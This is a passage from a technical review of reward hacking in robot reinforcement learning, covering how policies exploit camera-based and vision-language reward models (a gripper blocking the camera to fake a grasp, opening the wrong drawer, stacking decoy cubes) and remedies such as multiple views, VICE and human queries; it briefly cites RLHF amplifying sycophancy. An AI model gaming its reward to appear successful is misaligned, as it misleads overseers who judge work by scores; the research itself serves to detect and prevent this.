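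However, when a reward model outputs only "success" or "failure", every mistake about a failed task is a false positive. None of these studies measured how often such a model labels failed tasks as successes when the objects are in unusual poses, which would be the useful measurement. The targeted search by Alcorn and colleagues comes closest, but they aimed only for wrong labels that random poses had already produced.

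## Reward errors that depend on the camera's position

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI reported this in a short passage of *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced a new way of training policies from people's judgements.

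The images misled the human evaluators, not just a network. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model r̂ then learns to predict these choices, on the assumption that

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

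where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to each clip. If people prefer a fake grasp to an honest near miss nine times out of ten, the best fit gives the fake grasp an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2.

People keep comparing new clips while the policy trains, and Christiano and colleagues report that this prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This should work when people can see that the network is wrong. In this case, people also mistook the fake grasp for a real one, so new comparisons would have repeated the mistake. Even a network that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the fake grasp.

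OpenAI made it easier for people to judge depth by adding thick white lines to the scene, although a second camera was an obvious alternative. It gives no figures for how often the gripper only appeared to grasp the object or how well the lines worked.

### Why one camera is not enough

A camera records the direction that light comes from, not the distance it has travelled. Let X and Y be a point's sideways and vertical distances from the centre of the camera's view, and Z its distance straight ahead. The point appears in the image at

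(u, v) = (f · X/Z, f · Y/Z)

where f depends on the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves u and v unchanged, and so does multiplying them by any other positive number. Every point on a straight line from the camera therefore lands on the same pixel. If a gripper has to reach a target, a whole line of wrong positions looks right.

Real objects give some clues to depth, such as shadows and apparent size, but these can be faint. Suppose a camera is 1.2 metres from the target, and its image is 256 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A gripper 10 centimetres to one side of the target appears about 18 pixels away from it. If a gripper 10 centimetres wide is instead 10 centimetres too close to the camera, it appears in the right place and looks less than 2 pixels wider than it should.

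Tu and colleagues note that a cube resting on a second cube can look much like a cube standing behind it, although only the first arrangement completes a stacking task. They also point out that a gripper moving towards its target may cross one camera's image while barely moving in another's. A reward model that uses the second camera would have little evidence of progress.

Actuation noise does not protect against this kind of error, because appearing to reach a target takes less precision than reaching it. A gripper has to get three position coordinates right to reach the target, but only two to line up with it in the camera's view. If the tolerance in each coordinate is one standard deviation of the noise, the gripper reaches the target 32 percent of the time and lines up with it 47 percent of the time.

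### A reaching task with one camera

In 2025, three students at Stanford University tested whether a policy would exploit a vision-language model in the same way. They used a simulated task in which a robot arm must move its gripper to a red sphere, partly because it resembled the 2017 case. An ordinary reinforcement learning method had already solved the task with the simulator's own reward, so the arm could do it.

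Before training anything, the students placed the gripper in various positions and had Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, score images of each position. They then measured the correlation between its scores and the true distance to the target, with the sign chosen so that a perfect reward would have a correlation of 1.

| How the gripper's position varied | Correlation with true closeness |
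|---|---|
| Across the image | 0.6 |
| Along the line of sight | −0.2 |
| At random | 0.1 |

Ignoring depth does not fully explain the last figure. If the gripper's offsets from the target are normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, a score that measured sideways and vertical distance perfectly but ignored depth would have a correlation of about 0.8, so Gemma-3's scores must have had other errors.

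The students then trained a policy on these scores for about 35 hours and tested it on 100 random target positions. More than 80 percent of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The camera looked diagonally across the workspace, so moving along its line of sight changed the gripper's two horizontal coordinates together. The final errors in those two coordinates had a correlation of 0.90.

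The gripper ended within 0.05 units of the target, close enough to count as a success, in only 7 percent of episodes. Those successes may have been luck. A policy that always lined the gripper up perfectly but stopped at a random point up to 0.5 units in front of or behind the target would succeed 10 percent of the time.

The students blame the model's weak spatial reasoning, but their published prompt also encouraged the exploit. They asked the model for the distance between the gripper and the sphere in pixels, which measures distance in the image rather than in the room. They also told it that if the sphere was not visible, it must be behind the gripper, and the gripper was therefore probably close to it. A model with perfect depth perception that followed these instructions would still have given a high score to a gripper that only blocked the camera's view of the sphere. The experiment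 is therefore better evidence of how a policy responds to a reward that ignores depth than of how well vision-language models perceive depth.

### Training with a second view

To fix this, the students scored half of their parallel simulations from a front view and the other half from a side view. The success rate rose to 41 percent. The final positions no longer formed a line, and 95 percent of episodes ended within 0.12 units of the target.

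This is an expectation over viewing conditions, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), but here the designer imposes it on the policy. With one camera, the distribution of views V is a single point. With two, the policy's objective becomes

maximize ½ E[R(front(s))] + ½ E[R(side(s))]

where s is the state the policy reaches. Suppose each view gives a score equal to minus the distance it can see between gripper and target. If the gripper is too close to the front camera by an amount y but otherwise correctly placed, the front view scores it 0, which is the maximum. The side view scores it −y, so the average is −y/2. Only a gripper at the target gets the maximum from both.

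Averaging over views helps an EOT attacker find an error that appears in all of them, but it also lets a reward designer reduce the reward for errors that appear in only some. An exploit can still earn a higher average reward than a partial result if it scores very highly from one camera. In the reaching task, though, the policy can correct its depth without lowering its reward from the front view.

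Choosing the camera view at random works only if the policy can't detect which view is used to compute its reward. Otherwise, it could learn to line up with the front camera in some episodes and the side camera in others, and earn full reward without ever reaching the target. The students' software replaced only the reward, so the policy presumably couldn't detect the view, but a policy that receives the same camera images as its reward model could.

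The two cameras' lines of sight through the target also have to be different enough. They normally cross only at the target, but if the cameras face each other from opposite sides, they are the same line. The second camera would then show what is hidden in the first camera's view of the gripper, but would be almost as poor at measuring depth.

The students tested one simulated task with two views, and long training times limited them to a few runs. They also report the original success rate inconsistently, as 7 percent in the results section and zero in the discussion. Either way, the improvement is large, as expected from the geometry. But the policy still missed the target in 59 percent of episodes, so the second view fixed the systematic depth error without making the reward accurate enough for the task. The students call the remedy specific to this environment and expect it to fail in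 many others.

### Other tests of multiple cameras

More recent research has used multiple cameras on harder tasks, mainly to improve learning rather than to catch exploits. *MVR* (Lirui Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoids with a reward based partly on how well videos of their movements matched a written description. Each video showed the humanoid from the front, back, left or right, chosen at random. The table compares this with using one fixed view. The maximum return is 1,000.

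| Task | Four fixed views, worst to best | Random view |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 912–931 | 919 |
| Run | 568–875 | 749 |
| Slide | 560–658 | 735 |
| Sit on a chair (hard version) | 452–724 | 757 |

For sitting, the two side views worked better than the front and back views, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the distance between robot and chair being easier to see from the side. The reaching task has the same geometry. They report that using four views instead of one added 96 to 98 points on running, sliding and sitting, but these figures match the gains over one particular side view. Random views scored 77 points higher than the best fixed view on sliding and 33 higher on sitting, but 126 lower on running. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and results often varied by more than 100 points between runs.

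Random views are a reasonable choice when nobody knows which camera is best, but a well-placed single camera can do better. These experiments can't show whether random views prevent exploitation, because the simulator's own task reward was always part of the total. In the sitting task, the simulator's reward was mistakenly high whenever the robot was close to the chair, and the visual reward corrected this by giving low scores to robots that were leaning on the chair or sitting on its leg.

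Ateş and colleagues used their six cameras on a task from the same simulated family as the Stanford one. The policy that learned to pick up the cube was trained with a separate written description for each stage of the task. With a single description of the finished task, training failed even with all six cameras; the score barely changed during the early stages.

Their policy's success is also weaker evidence against exploitation than it appears. During the main stage of training, the true distance between the gripper and the cube determined which description applied, and the policy received a bonus when the simulator confirmed that it had lifted the cube. A misleading camera view can't change the true distance or whether the cube was lifted.

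*Robo-Dopamine*, a study on physical robots, reports that its reward model is more accurate with several cameras because when one camera's view is blocked, another can often show what it misses. Policies trained with the multi-view reward averaged 95.2 percent success on eight real-world tasks. But the main comparison was with other training methods, not with the same reward limited to one camera, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra views.

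A poorly placed camera can also make a reward worse. Tu and colleagues tested Liang and colleagues' reward model on videos of a simulated robot picking up a cube. The best single camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view did not reliably fix the problem. On a peg-insertion task, it lowered the correlation from 0.743 to 0.646.

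The model did much better when it processed both images together, and most of the benefit came from combining the images rather than from information about where the cameras were. In the two-camera tests on the cube task, adding that information reduced the error by only 10 to 14 percent. With a single camera, it reduced the error by 14 to 27 percent, but knowing a camera's position can't reveal something that the robot's arm is hiding. Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on these scores, and their real-robot recordings contain no failed episodes, so the improvement does not show that their model would resist exploitation.

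### Errors that every view shares

Extra cameras help against a line-of-sight illusion because it disappears from a different angle. Some visual errors persist from other angles, and each extra camera can then make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues, for example, used a small textured ball to disrupt robot policies. The robots had three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist, and the researchers varied how many of them could see the ball. The table gives the range across two models and two levels of difficulty.

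| Cameras that could see the ball | Drop in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One | 14.3–18.6 |
| Two | 24.7–31.2 |
| Three | 31.2–39.9 |

The researchers had optimized the ball's texture to work at any rotation and over a range of sizes, much as EOT would, so a second camera gave the policy another misleading image. The cameras' positions mattered as well as their number. The ball reduced the policy's performance more when only the wrist cameras saw it than when only the overhead camera did. Yang and colleagues think this is because the wrist cameras provide more of the information needed for the task.

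This comparison has limits. In the researchers' standard set-up, the ball was always visible to at least two cameras, which may have favoured textures that work best when visible to several cameras. The drops were also measured against scenes with no ball, so the ball's presence, rather than its texture, might account for part of them. The target was a policy, not a reward model. A robot in training can't print a texture, but it may be able to use one already in the scene, for instance by turning a patterned object towards the cameras.

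A robot can more easily produce an error shared across camera views when the reward model confuses one task with another. If the model doesn't distinguish the intended drawer from another one, the wrong drawer standing open will probably score as well from the side as from the front.

In simulation, designers can check for camera-dependent errors by rescoring a trained policy's final states from a camera not used in training. If the score drops sharply even though the new camera has a clear view of the objects, the policy was probably exploiting the original camera's viewpoint. If the score stays high, the robot may have done the task, or the reward model may be making the same error from every angle.

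## Success classifiers as rewards on physical robots

Many physical robots, including those in SERL and HIL-SERL, get their reward from a success classifier. To train the classifiers in HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues steered the robot by hand and clicked a button when it completed the task. They labelled the images from those moments 1 and the rest 0, then trained a small network on top of a standard image network.

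For a success image, the training error is −log p, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. For a failure image it is −log(1 − p). The finished classifier can then provide the logarithmic reward that *SERL* offers:

r = log p(success | image)

The reward is −0.01 for an image with p = 0.99, −0.69 for one with p = 0.5, and −4.6 for one with p = 0.01. The highest reward a policy can get is 0.

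### Why maximizing the score finds false positives

Training does not discourage a policy from visiting unfamiliar states, where the classifier is least reliable. This problem is worse early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a new policy's images shows a real success, and the classifier passes every success and 1 percent of failures. Out of 100,000 images, it passes 100 successes and 999 failures. The classifier is 99 percent accurate, yet about nine in ten of the images it passes are false positives, and training makes the behaviour that produced them more common.

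Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The policy had learned to move the arm "in a peculiar way" that the classifier's failure images did not show. Singh argues that to prevent such errors, those images would have to cover everywhere the robot could go. For some HIL-SERL tasks, Luo and colleagues recorded extra examples of likely mistakes, but this helps only with errors that people can anticipate.

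### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the policy supply the failures. Their method, VICE, needs examples of the finished task but no failure examples. It works as follows:

1. Collect success examples, and start with an untrained policy and classifier.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Train the classifier to separate the success examples from the visited states, labelling every visited state a failure.
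4. Update the policy to score higher under the new classifier, then go back to step 2.

If the policy finds a false positive, the next round of training includes it as a failure and its score falls. The obvious objection is that the policy's real successes also get the label "failure". But they look like the success examples, so the classifier sees the same kind of image with both labels. With equal numbers of success examples and visited states, the best possible classifier gives an image the score

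q / (q + ρ)

where q is how common the image is among the success examples and ρ is how common it is among the visited states. An exploit that never appears among the success examples scores 0. A real success that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5, so the policy still gains by doing the task. However, if the policy succeeds in a way that is nine times as common among its own states as among the examples, the score is only 0.1. VICE therefore needs success examples that cover the different ways a finished task can look.

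Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by building the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier:

D(s, a) = p̂(s, a) / (p̂(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here p̂ is the part the classifier learns, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p̂ − log π. The first term measures resemblance to the success examples. The second term, like the bonus in *SERL*, favours varied actions.

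Retraining can't help when a fake grasp produces the same image as a real one, because q and ρ are then the same for both.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE only in simulation. They compared it with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a random policy, and with a correct reward that was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

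| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawling to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. VICE did better on all three tasks, and on two of them it also beat the correct reward, which has no false positives. Removing false positives therefore can't be the whole reason for VICE's advantage. Fu and colleagues attribute the rest to a shaping effect, in which the learned score also rises for states on the way to the goal. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on the distances between arm, object and goal.

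### Asking a person about the highest score

VICE needs many success examples. The pushing task used 10,000, which would be impractical to photograph on a real robot. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) starts with about 80 and adds more labels during training. From time to time, the system shows a person an image of the visited state that the classifier scores highest, and the person labels it a success or a failure.

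That image is either a real success, which adds a correct positive example, or the worst false positive among the candidates. Most labels for randomly chosen images would only confirm obvious failures. Each task took 25 to 75 queries and one to four hours of robot time.

The researchers used camera images to train a physical robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The cloth task shows why they wanted a visual reward. When they rewarded the arm for its gripper's position instead, it moved straight to the final position without draping the cloth. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

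| Physical arm | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE and queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials are enough to distinguish a success rate of 0 percent from one of 100 percent, but not 60 percent from 100. A policy with a true success rate of 80 percent would score 60 percent or less about one time in eight, and 100 percent about one time in nine. The trials also measure only how reliable a trained policy is, not how often training would produce one that good. It is therefore unclear why queries alone worked better for the mug and VICE alone for the book. The combined method's advantage over the fixed classifier is much too large to be explained by chance in the trials.

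### Exploitation or weak guidance

Singh and colleagues blame the fixed classifier's failures on exploitation. But a policy can also fail because its reward gives too little guidance. If nearly every state earns the same low score, the scores don't show which changes are improvements.

Their own simulations show that policies can fail even when the reward has no false positives to exploit. On the harder simulated tasks, policies trained with a correct sparse reward, one given only for actual success, also failed in most runs. On a door-opening task, all but one run failed. The physical experiments had no such control, so a success rate of zero there could come from exploitation, weak guidance or both.

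The success of the remedies also doesn't show whether the original problem was false positives or a lack of guidance, because VICE both removes false positives and adds guidance. Singh and colleagues also used mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Mixup makes the score change more gradually between failure and success, which would help a policy that lacked guidance.

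The results with queries alone are better evidence that the policy was exploiting the classifier. Labeling at most 75 of the highest-scoring images raised success from 0 to 60 percent on the mug and to 100 percent on the cloth. We would expect this if a few false positives were misleading the policy, although some of the labels will have marked new successes, which could also have improved the guidance.

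A fixed classifier can also work well on a physical robot. *SERL* used ordinary binary classifiers for routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins, and the policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Training started from 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from earlier data such as these. On cable routing, the policies succeeded five times as often as one trained only to imitate 100 demonstrations, so demonstrations alone were not enough. But demonstrations lead the policy to real rewards and keep it near the kind of images the classifier was trained on, so they could have prevented either kind of failure.

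The two explanations predict different learned scores for a policy that fails. The score should be high if the policy is exploiting the reward and low if it lacks guidance. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 40 tasks, 34 simulated and six on a physical robot. Each policy began with random movements, and its only reward came from a vision-language model's estimates of progress.

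When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, most failures came from policies exploiting it. With SOLE-R1, a smaller model that the researchers had trained to track progress in robot videos, failed policies usually received low scores. In a hand review of 100 attempts, the researchers attributed 42 percent of failures with GPT-5 to the model scoring attempts as successful when the images contradicted this, for example by treating a hidden object as a lifted one, compared with 9 percent for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34 percent, was missing brief events such as first contact with an object. Policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 and on 7 with GPT-5.

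Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 without the failed attempts they had generated by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. Exploitation rose substantially, even though this version still learned from successful videos with sections played backwards. This suggests that reversed videos, which Liang and colleagues also use to train their reward model, can't replace real failures.

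### Rewriting a vision-language model's instructions

A policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* clearly exploited its reward, which rose even though the policy never completed the nut-assembly task. Christian Gumbsch and colleagues ran that experiment five times in simulation. They queried the model for a reward at every step, which gave the policy many chances to collect false positives, whereas in their main experiments they queried it only at the end of an episode.

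Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instructions before training begins. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that stop at different points, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model sees some of the first model's mistakes on these clips and proposes new instructions. The system keeps the new version if it raises

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognized)

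Because the weight is small, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. Instructions that reject everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, although no policy could learn from them. The researchers repeat the search from ten starting points to avoid getting stuck on such instructions.

| Simulated task | Successes recognized, before → after | Failures passed, before → after |
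|---|---|---|
| Placing a can in a container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

Before the new instructions, the model made different errors on the tasks. On the nut-and-peg task, it was more likely to pass an unfinished attempt than a finished one. On the stick task, it rejected every attempt, so the robot had no false passes to exploit but also no rewards to learn from. The new instructions helped on the stick task because the model then accepted some successful attempts.

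The zeros in the last column are less reassuring than they look because they come from the same clips that the search used. Those clips are unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so they include none of the strange failures that a policy might find. Some of the new instructions also describe odd conditions, such as a version for closing a box that requires the robot to lift the box off the table, which is not part of the task.

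Even so, the new instructions raised success rates in simulation by up to 40 percent, and on some tasks the policies came close to those trained on the ground-truth reward. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20 percent higher than with the original instructions, and about the same as with a ground-truth reward based on the gripper's position. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if visual conditions change.

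### How the remedies compare with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier more robust. The defender searches for changes that fool the current classifier, trains on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. In the notation used for the panda image, the aim is to

minimize over θ: E[max J(θ, I + ρ, ℓ)], with each pixel of ρ limited to ε

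VICE has the same two steps, and the policy does the maximizing. Luo and colleagues compare VICE to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The main difference is where the correct labels come from. Adding a faint pattern to an image leaves its old label ℓ correct, but a robot's new state might be a failure or a real success. VICE labels it a failure either way and relies on the success examples to limit the harm from mislabeled successes. With active queries, a person decides the label, but that person can make mistakes, as OpenAI's evaluators did with the fake grasp.

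*EvoHIL* (2026) describes a compromise in which people only confirm successes. The classifier can give a reward by itself if its score stays above a high threshold for several consecutive frames, but the image stays labeled "failure" unless a person confirms the success. A confident false positive therefore can't enter the training data as a success. However, real successes that nobody confirms are also labeled failures, which lowers the classifier's scores.

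The methods that retrain the classifier correct an error only after the policy has reached it, and the correction may not last. Fu and colleagues' algorithm takes each round's failure examples from the current policy, so the classifier could stop rejecting an old exploit and the policy could return to it. The version in *SERL* instead keeps every visited state. Demo2Reward is weaker at correcting errors because it finalizes its instructions before the policy has found any errors, and the policy then has all of training to find those the instructions missed.

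Recent results on physical robots support continuing to update the reward model during policy training. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) alternated between training the policy and updating its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. Success rates were 8 to 12 percent higher than with a fixed reward model, for the same amount of data and policy training. The gain may come from fewer false positives or from better guidance, as with VICE.

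Gleave and colleagues tested their retrained runner by training a new adversary against it. The equivalent here would be to freeze the final classifier, train a new policy on it from scratch and check the results against ground truth. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks on robot policies, points out that the evidence that a reward model resists exploitation comes from that model's own developers. It proposes an easier test that needs no ground truth, in which other models that the policy never trained on score the attempts that the training reward model passed. The reported result is the share of those attempts that the other models reject.

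Such a panel would miss any error its members share. This is a practical concern because Lee and colleagues' reward model, SOLE-R1 and the model that Demo2Reward instructs are all versions of the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

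## Rewards that pay for acting on the wrong object

Confusing two drawers may be one of the errors that different reward models share. In their *CriticHack* experiments, Luo and colleagues trained policies against two separately developed reward models, Robometer (Liang and colleagues) and RoboReward (Lee and colleagues). Both models gave high scores to a robot that opened the upper drawer when told to open the middle one. Training against either model made the robot do this more often.

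### The drawer experiment

The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ended less open than that and the robot pulled the upper drawer, which started partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator determined both outcomes from the drawers' actual positions. The table gives the results for 512 simulated test episodes per policy and 120 trials per condition with a physical arm.

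| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong object, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. The ground-truth reward, which measured how far the middle drawer ended up open, raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. After three more runs with each reward, the gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 8.3 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 times.

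On the physical arm, the policies trained against Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Each Robometer policy made this mistake in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each ground-truth policy. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25.

Someone who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well. To see where the new mistakes came from, Luo and colleagues took a second starting policy and compared its results on the same test episodes before and after training. Over five runs, among the episodes that had first failed in some way other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 episodes changed from a success to a wrong-object failure. Training mostly replaced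 attempts that had achieved little, sometimes with the right action and sometimes with the wrong one.

### What the reward models learned from

Both models' developers had tried to prevent this kind of mistake by training on videos with mismatched instructions. Robometer, which estimates both progress and the probability of success, also learns from pairs of videos by predicting which one better fits an instruction. Some pairs show a good and a bad attempt at the same task, and others show different tasks.

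The pairs of videos showing different tasks may have been too easy to teach Robometer which of two similar drawers an instruction means. When Liang and colleagues tested it on new robots and scenes, it chose the right video 97.6 percent of the time when the tasks differed, but 82.5 percent when only the quality of the attempt differed.

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues had language models write the mismatched instructions. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. Their scoring rules give the lowest score to handling the wrong object. For instructions meant to earn the higher partial scores, they prompt the language model not to switch to another instance of the object, such as from a cabinet to its upper door. The intended labels are right, so a reward model can learn the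 difference between two drawers this way, but only from videos that show both.

RoboReward's drawer test on a physical robot could not have revealed rewards for acting on the wrong object, because the box had only one handle. In that test, training with RoboReward raised success from 10 to 80 percent, close to the 90 percent achieved with human-provided rewards.

Liang and colleagues found the problem in RoboReward when they trained a real robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved something else. It produced 45 false positives and 6 true positives, while Robometer produced no false positives and 18 true positives. After training, the robot succeeded 85 percent of the time with Robometer and 55 percent with RoboReward. In a second task, RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot dropped a piece of corn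 near a pot instead of in it, and the trained policy kept dropping corn around the dish rack.

A bowl is easier to distinguish from the objects around it than one drawer is from the next, so Robometer's good results with the bowl might not carry over to drawers. Luo and colleagues tested this by rescoring 3,584 stored drawer episodes with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", the average score for episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. Under "open the top drawer", the same episodes averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for episodes in which the robot had opened the top drawer. Robometer's score depended heavily on whether the instruction was about opening a drawer, but it did not reliably reflect which drawer. RoboReward had the same problem, with corresponding averages of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5.

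### Why the accuracy check passes

A common test of a reward model is whether it scores successes above failures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and random scores get 0.5.

Robometer distinguished successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 episodes. Its AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures counted were those in which the robot acted on the wrong object.

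The overall figure hides the weakness because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognize. The AUROC against those was 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been 0.76. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer did score wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

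### Which outcomes become more common

AUROC compares the scores of failures and successes, but a failure can become more common without outscoring successes if it outscores the behavior it replaces.

This follows from the KL-penalized objective described earlier, whose best solution multiplies each episode's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Adding up all the episodes with outcome c gives that outcome's new share:

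p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c) / M

Here p₀(c) is the starting share, M(c) is the average of exp(R/β) over episodes with outcome c, and M is the same average over all episodes. When the penalty is strong, R/β is small and exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β. Therefore

p(c) / p₀(c) ≈ 1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all episodes) / β

The outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, and less common if it is below.

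In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32. The other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. We can estimate the effect of training by treating every episode with a given outcome as if it had that outcome's mean score. With 1/β = 2, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Predicted share | Measured share |
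|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 1/β = 2 is a convenient choice that gives changes of about the right size. The calculation does explain why both outcomes grow together. If the reward were instead 1 for success and 0 for everything else, raising success to the same 30 percent would reduce wrong-object failures to about 12 percent.

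Luo and colleagues predicted the changes more carefully by using each episode's own score and choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. For Robometer, they predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Because fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For one control reward, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but the measured rise was 16.

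The same condition applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) to explain why training on human preferences can make a model more likely to agree with its users.

When optimization is stronger, it matters more which outcome has the very highest scores. The second starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and its successes 0.63. Repeating the simplified calculation with those scores gives:

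| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Success rises at first, while there are still many low-scoring failures to replace. Once those are gone, wrong-object failures start replacing successes.

Luo and colleagues saw this later stage in a smaller experiment. Their policies turn random noise into movements, so the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs with one training method, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so anyone tracking the success rate would at least have seen that training had gone wrong.

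### Predicting what happens with stacked cubes

The drawer rule compares wrong-object failures with all episodes because opening the upper drawer can replace any other behaviour, but that isn't always the right comparison.

In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose a cube mostly by position, so it tended to stack the other one if the two swapped places. Stacking the decoy therefore mainly replaced stacking the target, and the useful comparison was between those two outcomes.

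Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the similar red decoy, position affected the scores more than which cube was stacked. Before training, Luo and colleagues used these scores to make a prediction for each of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before → after |
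|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, similar red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, similar red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, both decoys used in training | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training with the ground-truth reward eliminated decoy stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two arrangements, training against Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent, so swapping the cubes was enough to make a harmful reward useful.

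In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all episodes, so the drawer rule would have wrongly predicted an increase.

The third prediction required knowing even more about the policy. Taken alone, the similar red decoy scored higher than the target. But the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, so Luo and colleagues combined the two sets of scores, and the combined scores favoured the target. A policy that could respond to each colour separately might have behaved differently. We therefore cannot apply the rule to a reward model alone.

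### Checking a reward before training

These results suggest a test that someone can run before any training:

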